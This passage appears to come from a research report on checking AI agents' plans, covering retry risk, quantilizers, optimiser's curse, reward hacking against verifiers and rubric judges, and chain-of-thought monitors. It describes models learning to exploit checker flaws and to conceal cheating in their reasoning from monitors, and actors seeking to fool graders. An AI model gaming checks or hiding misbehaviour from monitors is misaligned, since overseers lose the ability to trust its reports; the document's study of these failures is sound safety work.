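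A model can also stop on its own. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with important details missing. When the instructions required the models to quit if they could not rule out bad consequences, safety rose by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. Helpfulness fell so little partly because it was already low, averaging about 1 out of 3 without quitting. GPT-4o quit 58% of the tasks, and its helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85.

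Asking a person works only if the person pays attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of this coding agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. Users may reject plans for reasons other than safety, but they evidently read the plans. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while a language-model classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused only about 5%. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than in their own code.

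Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to block actions that go beyond what the user has authorised. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a blocked agent is told the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks a person what to do, or ends the session if nobody is there. In an early evaluation, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions that it should have blocked. The second kind of error is harder to recover from because the action goes ahead, while an agent that is wrongly blocked usually needs only one more attempt.

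### How retrying changes the risk

Suppose a share p of the generator's plans are bad, and the checker has a false acceptance rate f and a false rejection rate r. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- A bad plan passes, with probability pf.
- A good plan passes, with probability (1 − p)(1 − r).
- The checker rejects the plan, and nothing runs.

If the attempts are independent and the system keeps trying until a plan passes, rejections only cause delay. The risk therefore depends on how the first two outcomes compare:

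P(executed plan is bad) = pf / (pf + (1 − p)(1 − r))

Suppose a checker accepts 5% of bad plans (f = 0.05) and rejects 10% of good ones (r = 0.1). If the planner submits new plans until one is accepted, the accepted plan is bad about 0.6% of the time when a tenth of the plans are bad (p = 0.1) and 33% of the time when nine tenths are (p = 0.9). In the second case, a bad plan would run only 4.5% of the time if the planner had a single attempt.

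Many systems limit the number of attempts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a formula for the chance of ending up with a good answer after at most N attempts. The matching formula for a bad plan is

P(a bad plan runs) = (pf / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where s = pf + (1 − p)(1 − r) is the chance that any one plan passes. Four retry rules give these results with the same checker:

| Retry rule | Bad plan runs (p = 0.1) | Bad plan runs (p = 0.9) | Good plan runs (p = 0.9) | Nothing runs (p = 0.9) |
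|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.5% | 4.5% | 9.0% | 86.5% |
| Three attempts, then stop | 0.6% | 11.8% | 23.5% | 64.7% |
| Retry until a plan passes | 0.6% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Three attempts, then run the last one anyway | 0.9% | 75.7% | 24.3% | 0% |

The checker's false acceptance rate is 5% throughout, yet the chance of running a bad plan ranges from 0.5% to 75.7%. A filter's safety therefore depends on its generator and retry rule as well as its checker. Retrying is harmless only if the checker never accepts a bad plan (f = 0) and the system stops when its attempts run out. Kambhampati and colleagues have this case in mind when they argue that the generator need not be trustworthy. But f = 0 requires the checker to reject every plan that people would object to, even those the specification allows.

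Whether more attempts are worthwhile depends on how the harm from a bad plan compares with the benefit from a good one. With p = 0.9, one bad plan is run for every two good ones under each of the first three rules. If the harm is more than twice the benefit, each attempt makes the expected result worse, so it is best to make none.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in programs that had to pass a set of tests. When a wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for weak models it could be zero. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be harder, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but this reasoning does not depend on their age.

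Changing the generator can also change f, the share of bad plans that the checker accepts. Iyengar found that tests accept a larger share of wrong programs when a more capable model wrote them. A better generator produces fewer bad plans, but the checker may miss a larger share of them. Developers who connect an existing checker to a new model should therefore measure the checker's error rates again.

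### When attempts are not independent

The formula can badly underestimate the risk if some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose a generator always writes good plans for half its tasks and bad ones for the other half. Overall, p is 0.5, and the formula gives a risk of about 5%. But if the system retries until a plan passes, it eventually runs a bad plan for every task in the second half, so the true risk is 50%.

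Real models' success rates vary less sharply from task to task, but the effect is still large. Iyengar reports that a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solved 27% of 128 mathematics problems on an average attempt. If all the problems had been equally hard, the model would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The measured success rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

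Checkers repeat their mistakes too. In another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges, so a second or third judge would often have approved the same error. A symbolic checker is an extreme case because it accepts every plan whose only fault is one its rules don't cover. Each retry gives the generator another chance to produce such a fault.

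### Repairing the plan

Telling the generator what was wrong can lower p for the next attempt. Sankar and colleagues compared two kinds of rejection in simulated customer service, using five models with up to 27 billion parameters. The model was told either only that its action had not run, or which rule it had broken, along with a hint such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

| | No checker | Bare rejection | Rejection with feedback |
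|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Rejected actions that later ran compliantly | – | 5.5% | 9.1% |

When a rejection came without feedback, agents often tried the same action again. Feedback made this less common, though its effect on task completion could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The 9.1% recovery rate is low partly because some of the rejected actions should never run, so correctly refusing to cancel a non-refundable ticket counts as a failure to recover.

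Some models need more feedback than others after a rejection. In *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly all its tasks when the system simply blocked unsafe actions, while some other models did substantially better when guided towards a permitted alternative. A short repair loop can be enough. In *Organizational Control Layer* (2026), a study of agents that negotiate sales, the agent recovered from a rejection and reached a valid agreement in 42 of 50 episodes under the control system.

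Detailed feedback can reveal private information. If a checker rejects a seller's offer for exceeding the buyer's secret price limit, an exact counterexample would disclose the limit. One of the negotiation setups in *Organizational Control Layer* therefore removes the limit from the feedback. It also allows only one revision, and if that fails, the seller takes no action in that round.

A program can search for a repair instead of asking the model for one. Sankar and colleagues replayed 1,613 rejections, of which 252 resulted from a wrong value in the action, such as the wrong payment method. For 88 of these, their program found a different value and proved that the new action obeyed the rules, typically in 2 milliseconds. The search ran after the tasks had ended, so the experiment did not test whether it would help agents complete more tasks.

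An action can obey the rules without being what the user wants. Most of the 88 repairs sent a refund to the original payment method, but 18 switched the payment for a flight change from a travel certificate to a card. A customer who wanted to use up the certificate might prefer to keep the old flight. Developers have to specify which changes preserve the user's intent, and this specification can be wrong too. As a safeguard, the system applies a customer's approval only to the exact action they saw.

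### The verifier tax

The safe success rate is suitable for comparing these responses because broken rules and unfinished tasks both lower it. The Soteria experiments also used this measure.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) used this measure in 2,970 simulated customer-service episodes with two small open models. In the version with the strictest checks, one copy of the model planned each step, another proposed an action and a third checked it against the company's policy. After a rejection, the model could revise the action, up to a limit of three attempts.

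The checker intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. Success after an intervention ranged from about 21% in simpler airline tasks to almost zero in retail. Agents with checks used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as agents without them. Sah and colleagues call this extra token use the verifier tax.

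Readers may conclude that blocking unsafe actions made the agents useless, but the results without a checker do not support this:

| Model and tasks | Completed: no checker | Completed: policy checker | Safe success: no checker | Safe success: policy checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
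| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The checker barely changed how many tasks the agents completed, and it never lowered the safe success rate. The models were already very poor at completing tasks within the rules. Episodes with a checker rejection but no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for episodes with neither. GPT-OSS-20B's near-zero recovery in retail is based on only three safety rejections.

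The main caveat is the retry rule, under which the system ran the third attempt even if the checker had rejected three in a row, as in the bottom row of the earlier table. This rule would be dangerous in practice, but it hardly affected the results because it applied in only 28 episodes. When the researchers counted those episodes as failures, no success rate changed by more than the equivalent of one episode.

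Many of the violations instead arose because the checker and the audit applied different rules. The checker had instructions to always approve searches for a customer's record, but the audit could count a search as a violation if the model had made up the details it used. Many completions can therefore be unsafe even when the interception rate is high.

Dantas and colleagues note that the verifier tax finding rests on this one study and needs independent replication. Other experiments have had better results. For example, Soteria's guided retries and runtime monitor raised safe success for all four models tested.

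### Enforcing rules while the model writes

A system can also avoid some rejections by steering the model before it finishes an action. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system of this kind called Agent-C. Suppose an agent is about to look up a customer's order without confirming who the customer is:

1. The model writes the name of the tool and its inputs.
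2. Agent-C retrieves the facts that the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
3. A solver adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and tests whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules.
4. If none could, Agent-C deletes the call, and the model writes a different one, such as a request to identify the customer.

If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C records an error and the forbidden call never runs.

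With Agent-C, GPT-5's conformance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its safe success rate from 66.1% to 70.6%. The improvement came from checking each complete call before it ran and asking GPT-5 for another if the call failed the check. Agent-C could not enforce rules while GPT-5 was generating a call, because deleting and rewriting part of a call requires access to the model's probabilities for each next token, which commercial providers do not fully disclose.

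Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods directly on a small open model, Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Safe success, retail | Safe success, airline |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Check each complete call, ask again if it fails | 36.5% | 36.7% |
| Enforce rules during generation | 42.1% | 39.3% |

Both forms of Agent-C reached 100% conformance, and most of the gain came from checking complete calls. Enforcement during generation added 3 to 6 percentage points and cut the text the model wrote by 40% to 54%, because the model did not have to start again after every mistake.

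These results are very different from those in Sah and colleagues' *The Verifier Tax*, although both studies used small models on the same airline and retail benchmark. Agent-C's rules are formal and draw on the company's records, while the checker in *The Verifier Tax* was the same small model that proposed the actions. The studies also used different simulated customers and definitions of a violation, so the gap can't be attributed to formal rules alone. Agent-C's results still show that an agent can finish its work when some of its actions are blocked.

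A check of the whole plan can ensure that a required later action happens, but Agent-C, like a runtime monitor, cannot. Its solver tests whether a compliant continuation is logically possible, not whether the agent will find one. If the agent opens a file that it must later close and tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C can only end the session with an error.

Developers can combine the methods by enforcing rules on each action as the model writes the plan, then checking the complete plan. Fewer bad plans then reach the final check, but the benefit is smaller than the retry formula suggests if both stages use the same rules. Suppose enforcement reduces the share of bad plans from 90% to 10%. If the final checker still accepted 5% of bad plans (f = 0.05), retrying until a plan passes would carry a 0.6% risk of accepting a bad one. But if the remaining bad plans have only faults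 that the rules do not cover, the checker will accept all of them (f = 1), and the risk will be 11%.

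## What happens when plans are selected or trained to pass the check?

A checker that makes few mistakes on ordinary plans can make many more once the system favours plans that pass. How many more depends on how the system uses the verdicts. The system can reject some plans and run one that passes, run the highest-scoring of many plans, or train the generator to write plans that score well.

### Rejecting some plans

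Suppose a generator produces each possible plan π with a fixed probability, and c(π) ≥ 0 is the harm the plan would do. The checker accepts a share α of the plans. Then

E[c | accepted] = E[c × 1(accepted)] / α ≤ E[c] / α

where 1(accepted) equals 1 for a plan that passes and 0 for one that does not. The first step is just the definition of an average over the accepted plans. The second holds because no plan has negative harm, so leaving out the rejected plans cannot increase the total.

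If half the plans pass the check, accepted plans do, on average, at most twice as much harm as unfiltered plans. If 1% pass, they do at most a hundred times as much. Accepted plans reach these limits only if every rejected plan was harmless.

The bound assumes nothing about the checker's quality, so a reasonable checker usually does much better. If a tenth of plans are bad and the error rates are those in the earlier retry example, the bound is 12% bad plans among those accepted, while the true figure is 0.6%. The bound is most useful for harms the specification leaves out. For example, a household robot's specification might have no rule about breaking eggs. If one in 1,000 of its plans would break eggs and half of its plans pass, then at most one in 500 accepted plans will break eggs.

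If a system retries until a plan passes, α must be the acceptance rate for that specific request. A checker that accepts half of all plans may accept only one in 1,000 for a difficult request, and the bound then allows a thousandfold increase. The generator must also write each plan without learning from earlier rejections, because feedback changes the probabilities the bound starts from.

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizers* rely on the same bound. Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had a different name when Karnofsky criticised it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks actions by estimated value and picks one at random from the top few per cent of a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the base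 distribution, so the expected cost is at most ten times as high. A plan filter that runs a random plan from the top tenth of its generator's output is a 0.1-quantilizer over whole plans.

Suppose someone asks for a plan to reduce cancer rates. Spreading another fatal disease might score well, but people would almost never propose it, so a quantilizer based on human proposals would rarely choose it. Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher estimated value. The limit lets each action become up to ten times as likely as it is among human proposals, and the best strategy is to raise the probability of the highest-scoring actions by that much.

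The guarantee depends on the base distribution, and it weakens quickly when selection is repeated. If a system picks a ten-step plan from the top tenth of whole plans, any harmful plan becomes at most ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If it picks each step separately from the top tenth, a harmful sequence can become ten billion times as likely.

The score must also leave out only harms, not benefits. Suppose half of all plans do 10 points of unmeasured harm and the other half do 10 points of unmeasured good, so the average is zero. If a checker happens to accept only the harmful half, every accepted plan does 10 points of harm, although E[c]/α is still zero. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if the unmeasured effects have no limit in either direction, only imitating the base distribution carries a guarantee.

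Carey also tested quantilizers in three games with misleading scores. In one, a simulated robot had to hop forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned, and a program trained to maximise the score learned to fall over. Quantilizers, which imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, beat the maximising programs on the true objective in all three games. Compared with programs that imitated all the demonstrations, they did clearly better in the hopping game and somewhat worse in the other two.

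### Choosing the highest-scoring plan

Many systems draw N plans and run the best one, which *explained simply quantilizers* describes as a simpler method that is almost as good as quantilizing. The chosen plan cannot do more harm than all N plans together, so its expected harm is at most N × E[c]. Choosing the best of 1,000 plans gives the same upper bound on expected harm as accepting one plan in 1,000.

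To see what usually happens, suppose each plan has a true value V and the checker makes an error X, so that its score is U = V + X. Let V and X be independent standard normal variables, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 1,000 standard normal numbers averages about 3.24, so the best of 1,000 plans scores about 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each accounts for half of any given score:

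E[V | U = u] = u / 2

The winning plan is therefore worth about 2.3, and the other 2.3 points of its score are error. This is the *optimiser's curse*. The checker's errors average zero over all plans, but the plan with the highest score is likely to be one that it overrates.

Selection still helps here, because a random plan is worth 0 on average and the winner is worth 2.3. With normal errors, comparing more plans always raises the winner's expected true value. This can change if errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. For a simple example, suppose one plan in 10,000 also exploits a flaw in the checker that adds hundreds of points to the plan's score. The amount added varies widely and doesn't depend on the plan's true value.

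| Plans compared | Winner's score, no flaw | Winner's true value, no flaw | Chance that some plan exploits the flaw | Winner's true value, with flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10% | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 63% | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 6.2 | 3.1 | almost 100% | about 0 |

With the flaw, searching through more plans improves the winner up to a point, and then the gains disappear. At 100,000 plans, the winner is almost certainly the plan with the largest boost, which is no better than a random plan. If plans that exploit the flaw tend to be harmful, the winner is worse than a random plan.

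*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version for a checker that accepts every plan scoring above a threshold. If the checker's errors are independent of true value and heavy-tailed, with a sufficiently heavier tail than true value has, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected value of accepted plans back to the average for all plans. If the errors have very light tails, as normally distributed errors do, the expected value keeps rising as long as better plans exist.

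Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two open reward models, which mostly appeared light-tailed. An automated search for text with extreme scores found only modest ones. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but light-tailed scores do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. They also think the independence assumption fails in practice. For example, a plan that hides a spill may get a high score because it hides the spill, which is also what makes it bad.

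A bounded score, such as a pass-or-fail verdict, avoids the extreme case. But with a pass-or-fail verdict, many plans tie for the highest score, and the system still has to choose among the accepted plans.

### Should an agent aim for high evaluations?

In these calculations the search comes across the flaw by chance. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022, partly in joint work with Garrett Baker, that some designs for advanced AI would give the planner a reason to look for it. The argument runs as follows:

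1. In these designs, an *actor* proposes plans and a *grader* evaluates them, and the designers try to make the actor care about getting high evaluations.
2. Such an actor wants a high evaluation however it comes about, so it will prefer a plan that fools the grader to an honest plan with a lower evaluation.
3. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and nobody will build a grader that has no exploitable mistakes anywhere among them.
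4. A sufficiently capable actor will find these mistakes, and the plan with the highest evaluation will exploit them.
5. Designers should therefore not align agents to evaluations of plans. They should make agents care about whatever the evaluations are meant to measure.

Turner gives the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing what she would evaluate as working hard. At first, the boy studies either way. But suppose the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously rates any plan more highly if it involves him. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to exploit this error, but the boy who cares about her evaluations starts spending time near the gym teacher. As he gets cleverer, he finds larger errors to exploit.

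The argument depends mostly on step 3. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter. He thought adding more graders would not help, because the actor would still be trying to fool them.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that a grader only has to be good enough that the particular actor it is grading can't exploit its errors. The grader could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan, reject any plan to search for the grader's weaknesses, and refuse to let the actor become much more capable unless the grader improved too.

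Shah's main objection was to step 5, because the alternative has a similar weakness. Someone has to instil the right values, and training can instil slightly wrong ones. The boy might come to value difficulty itself, enrol in ever harder courses and get worse grades. Similarly, designers who want an AI that makes diamonds might mistakenly reward it for putting a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, and may end up with an AI that pursues pictures instead. To prevent this, they must evaluate its behaviour accurately during training, which is the problem they hoped to avoid.

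Turner answered that values can be imperfect without causing disaster. People love their mothers imperfectly and inconsistently but still treat them well. An agent with roughly the right values also doesn't want to exploit the flaws in those values, whereas an agent that wants high evaluations looks for flaws in the grader. Shah accepted that values need not be perfect but held that an agent would pursue seriously wrong ones, such as a desire for pictures of diamonds, just as hard.

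Charles Foster, who shared Turner's view, argued for it more formally in a later exchange with Shah. He said that an agent that seeks high evaluations is safe only if its designers both give it the intended motive and build a grader that it cannot exploit. An agent that values diamonds directly needs only the intended motive. Shah replied that both requirements depend on evaluating plans accurately, so solving one would probably solve the other. Foster still preferred agents that value the goal directly, but agreed that their advantage was not obvious.

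Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI and philosophy, asked how anyone would make the boy care about hard work. Turner had no complete method, but pointed out that some people do care about it, so such minds are possible. Dai also suggested that a careful grader could protect itself by not looking at a plan until it was sure that doing so was safe. Turner thought this would fail unless the whole procedure was perfectly robust.

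Dai and Turner disagreed most sharply over whether an AI should search for the best plan. Dai argued that an AI that does so will outcompete one that doesn't, so safety should not require giving up the search. Turner expected the opposite, because an agent that searches every plan has to spend effort defending its own judgement against the worst ones. In his view, a sensible agent considers a few plans and avoids lines of thought likely to mislead it. Dai doubted that this was enough, since people also consider few plans and still fall for scams and talk themselves into destructive ideologies. Turner conceded that such an agent could be fooled, but expected this to happen less often because the agent would not be trying to fool itself.

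Much of this debate does not apply to an ordinary plan filter. Turner explicitly excluded the case of a person who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. A language model that writes three household plans without regard to the checker is similar. Step 3 still applies because the checker will make mistakes, but nothing is searching for them, and the bounds above limit how much selecting from a few plans can amplify them. As Shah cautions, though, generating only a few plans is not safe in itself, because how the system came up with them also matters.

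A filter becomes more like Turner's case when its generator adapts to the checker. Detailed feedback after a rejection can steer the generator towards a bad plan that the rules miss. A capable generator might also try to get its plan approved to further its own goals. According to FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a main system is more likely to exploit a helper system, such as a checker, if it learns from the helper's output or understands its own situation.

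Dai compared the problem to that of charitable funders, who receive proposals from people who want the money. Funders try to make their evaluations harder to fool rather than give up on grant-making. Turner agreed that funders should do this, given that such applicants exist, but said that nobody designing a system from scratch should add them. Developers of plan filters are often in the funders' position, because they have to check plans from generators that someone else has trained.

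### Training on the checker's verdicts

A generator can learn to exploit a checker without any intent to do so. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes several responses, a program accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted responses more likely. If the program accepts a bad response, training reinforces that response too.

In the ideal case, this does no more than a filter would. Developers often penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, using a measure of the difference between two probability distributions called *KL divergence*. The best possible model under such a penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

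original probability × e^(r/β)

where r is 1 for accepted responses and 0 for rejected ones, and β is the strength of the penalty. Every accepted response to a given request becomes more likely by the same factor, so the mixture of good and bad among them does not change. If 20% of a generator's plans for a request pass, and a tenth of those are bad, then after strong ideal training nearly all its plans pass and a tenth are bad. A filter that retried until a plan passed would give the same result.

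Real training departs from this ideal because a model uses the same parameters for every request. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured the effect in a model small enough for them to calculate the probability of every answer. The model had to solve 64 multiplication problems, and for each one the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. This kept the checker's error rate fixed while the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

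Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training reduced this to 2.5%. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average, though the median was 11% because one very bad run out of ten pushed up the average. With a larger learning rate, all ten runs ended above their starting point, by 60 percentage points on average. In a version with separate parameters for each problem, the results did not depend on how many problems shared the error.

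Training on each problem affects how the model answers the others. If "07" earns a reward on only one of 64 problems, the other 63 train the model out of it, but if it earns a reward on all of them, every problem reinforces it. Two corrections to the checker that removed the same number of errors therefore led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. By the same reasoning, a faulty rule template is more dangerous in training than a mistake in a single rule. If every rule uses "eventually" where people meant "beforehand", the generator can learn one trick that passes the check on every task.

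The KL penalty does not reliably prevent such exploitation when scores are unbounded. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while barely changing its behaviour. Suppose a plan gains a million points by exploiting a flaw in the check. A generator that produces one such plan in every 100,000 raises its average score by 10, even though its other plans are no better than before.

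### Training against written criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, to answer medical and science questions. A language model judged each answer against a list of criteria, the same kind of list that an LLM judge of plans uses. Three stronger models formed a reference panel that had no influence on training. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met the whole panel rejected.

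| Judge used in training | Wrong new credits, medical | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria. That figure covers all criteria and the earlier figure covers only new credits, so they are not directly comparable, but a developer who saw only the 10% would have badly underestimated the effect of training. The model trained with the weaker judge also got worse on an independent medical test after step 200, while its training score kept rising. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern of exploitation.

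Both judges made similar mistakes, but the weaker one made them about seven times as often. In a third of the cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. A judge of plans could make the same mistake with "give the dose and lock the cabinet" by passing a plan that gives the dose but leaves the cabinet unlocked.

The stronger judge did not solve the problem of incomplete criteria. Judges who used the list of criteria preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

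Developers can look for a checker's mistakes before training a model against it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) studied realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and calls to software tools, and found that optimising against them produced behaviour with high rewards but low correctness. It recommends testing checkers beforehand on large numbers of unusual inputs and comparing strict and permissive versions. Developers can also audit some responses during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which corrections based on such audits reduce exploitation of the checker and improve correctness.

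An exact checker removes the problem for the rules it covers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) turned executable policy rules into rewards and compared them with seven deliberately degraded versions. Training on the exact rewards did not harm performance on other cases, but it did not significantly improve it either.

### Training against a monitor of the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a second model can monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. Developers can also use the monitor in training, by penalising the first model for whatever the monitor flags. The first model can then avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by no longer revealing the misbehaviour in its reasoning, and this training rewards both equally.

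*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that Baker and colleagues in 2025, and several later groups, found that training against a monitor can make a model's reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports the same effect. In one set of programming tasks, the model at first cheated less under pressure from the monitor, then learned to conceal the cheating in its reasoning and resumed cheating. A developer who stopped watching after the early improvement would have wrongly concluded that the pressure had worked. On mathematical tasks, the reasoning became less informative even when training used only the task reward, and pressure from a monitor made this worse.

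Leaving the monitor out of training therefore doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, models trained on faulty rewards learned to exploit them while reasoning mainly about the task in their instructions. A monitor flagged only 18% of the attempts that exploited the rewards.

Further training can undo part of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) started with a small model that had learned to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor. After training to make its reasoning more informative, the share of its programs that were actually correct rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. Much of the recovery came from the model solving the tasks properly, which it could already do to some extent, rather than from reasoning more openly about cheating.

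The same pressure would affect any explanation attached to a plan if a judge reads the explanation and training uses the verdict. Developers can limit this by keeping at least one checker out of the reward. Using that checker only to choose among 20 saved versions of the generator puts no more pressure on it than a best-of-20 comparison. If developers add it to the reward because it catches so much, the generator can start learning the checker's mistakes too.

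## Is checking a plan easier than making one, and can a checker catch everything?

Plan filters appeal to developers partly because a person or a simple program might be able to check plans from a generator far more capable than either. This works only if checking a plan is easier than making one. Much of the debate concerns the larger hope that people could delegate AI safety research to AI systems and check the results, but most of the arguments also apply to plans.

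Both sides often treat three different tasks as one. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of a diet: "Eat only bison and broccoli." It takes a moment to propose, but checking it could mean any of these:

| Task | Question about the diet | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the plan against a stated rule | Does it contain nuts? | The plan and the rule |
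| Predicting its consequences | Will people who follow it be healthier in ten years? | A good model of the human body, or years of trials |
| Judging those consequences | Is better health worth giving up bread? | Knowledge of what the person cares about |

Anyone can do the first in a moment. Wei meant the second when he listed the diet as harder to verify than to propose.

### The case that checking is easier

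A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but a finished grid takes a minute to check. NP is the class of problems in which every correct "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in polynomial time. P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve quickly. Almost all computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve.

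Checking a fixed sequence of actions against a rule takes little computation, while deciding whether any successful plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder than the hardest problems in NP. The advantage shrinks when plans are very long. Moving 30 discs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes more than a billion moves, and testing each move takes as long as it took the planner to write them down.

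Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that checking is easier than making far outside mathematics too. His examples include spectators who can tell who is winning a match they could never play, and buyers who can compare smartphones they could never build. His most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

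That figure is less impressive given how often the committees would agree by chance. The conference accepts about a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time. The committees can also agree and be wrong, since the same flaw may mislead both. Leike claimed only that the example shows it is easier to judge whether a paper will get into the conference than to write one that does.

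Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, holds that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. Physicists can test general relativity against observations far more easily than they could have invented it. Engineers can tell whether someone has built a good graphics chip by running programs on it.

Many of these examples depend on trying the thing out, but a plan filter has to judge a plan before anyone acts on it. Leike recognised that software can pose the same problem. A reviewer cannot test a program by running it if it might contain code that attacks the computer, and writing a new program might be easier than finding the hidden flaw. The everyday examples are therefore strong evidence that checking is easier than making when the checker can see the results, but weaker evidence when the checker has to predict them.

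### Programs that halt and piles of sand

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, rejects the general claim and points out that it is partly circular. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP does not establish that most problems people care about have easily checked solutions. His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

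Christiano replied that the example compares making one easy case with judging every possible case. Someone who has to build a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make it twelve inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches is much harder to judge, but the judge can ask for a taller pile instead of deciding. Similarly, a person who receives a program that may or may not halt can ask for one that obviously does.

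Wentworth answered that this fails against an adversary. If the author wants to deceive the checker, the plan that arrives will look as if it obviously passes. He added that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. Few people would feel competent to review papers if missing an error carried a death sentence. (Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either.)

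This part of the dispute is mostly about testing plans against rules. Christiano has the stronger argument when the checker demands a proof, because a deceptive author who could make a bad plan look good to a hurried reader still cannot get a sound checker to accept a proof of something false. Wentworth's objection still applies to checkers that judge by impressions, as people and language models do.

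### Finding flaws and confirming them

Christiano's main answer to the adversary is to divide the work. AI systems could look for flaws in a plan while people only confirm them. A security flaw, for example, can be very hard to find, because an attacker needs to hide only one and a defender has to search everywhere. Once someone reports the flaw, confirming it is usually easy, and in the worst case the reporter can demonstrate the attack.

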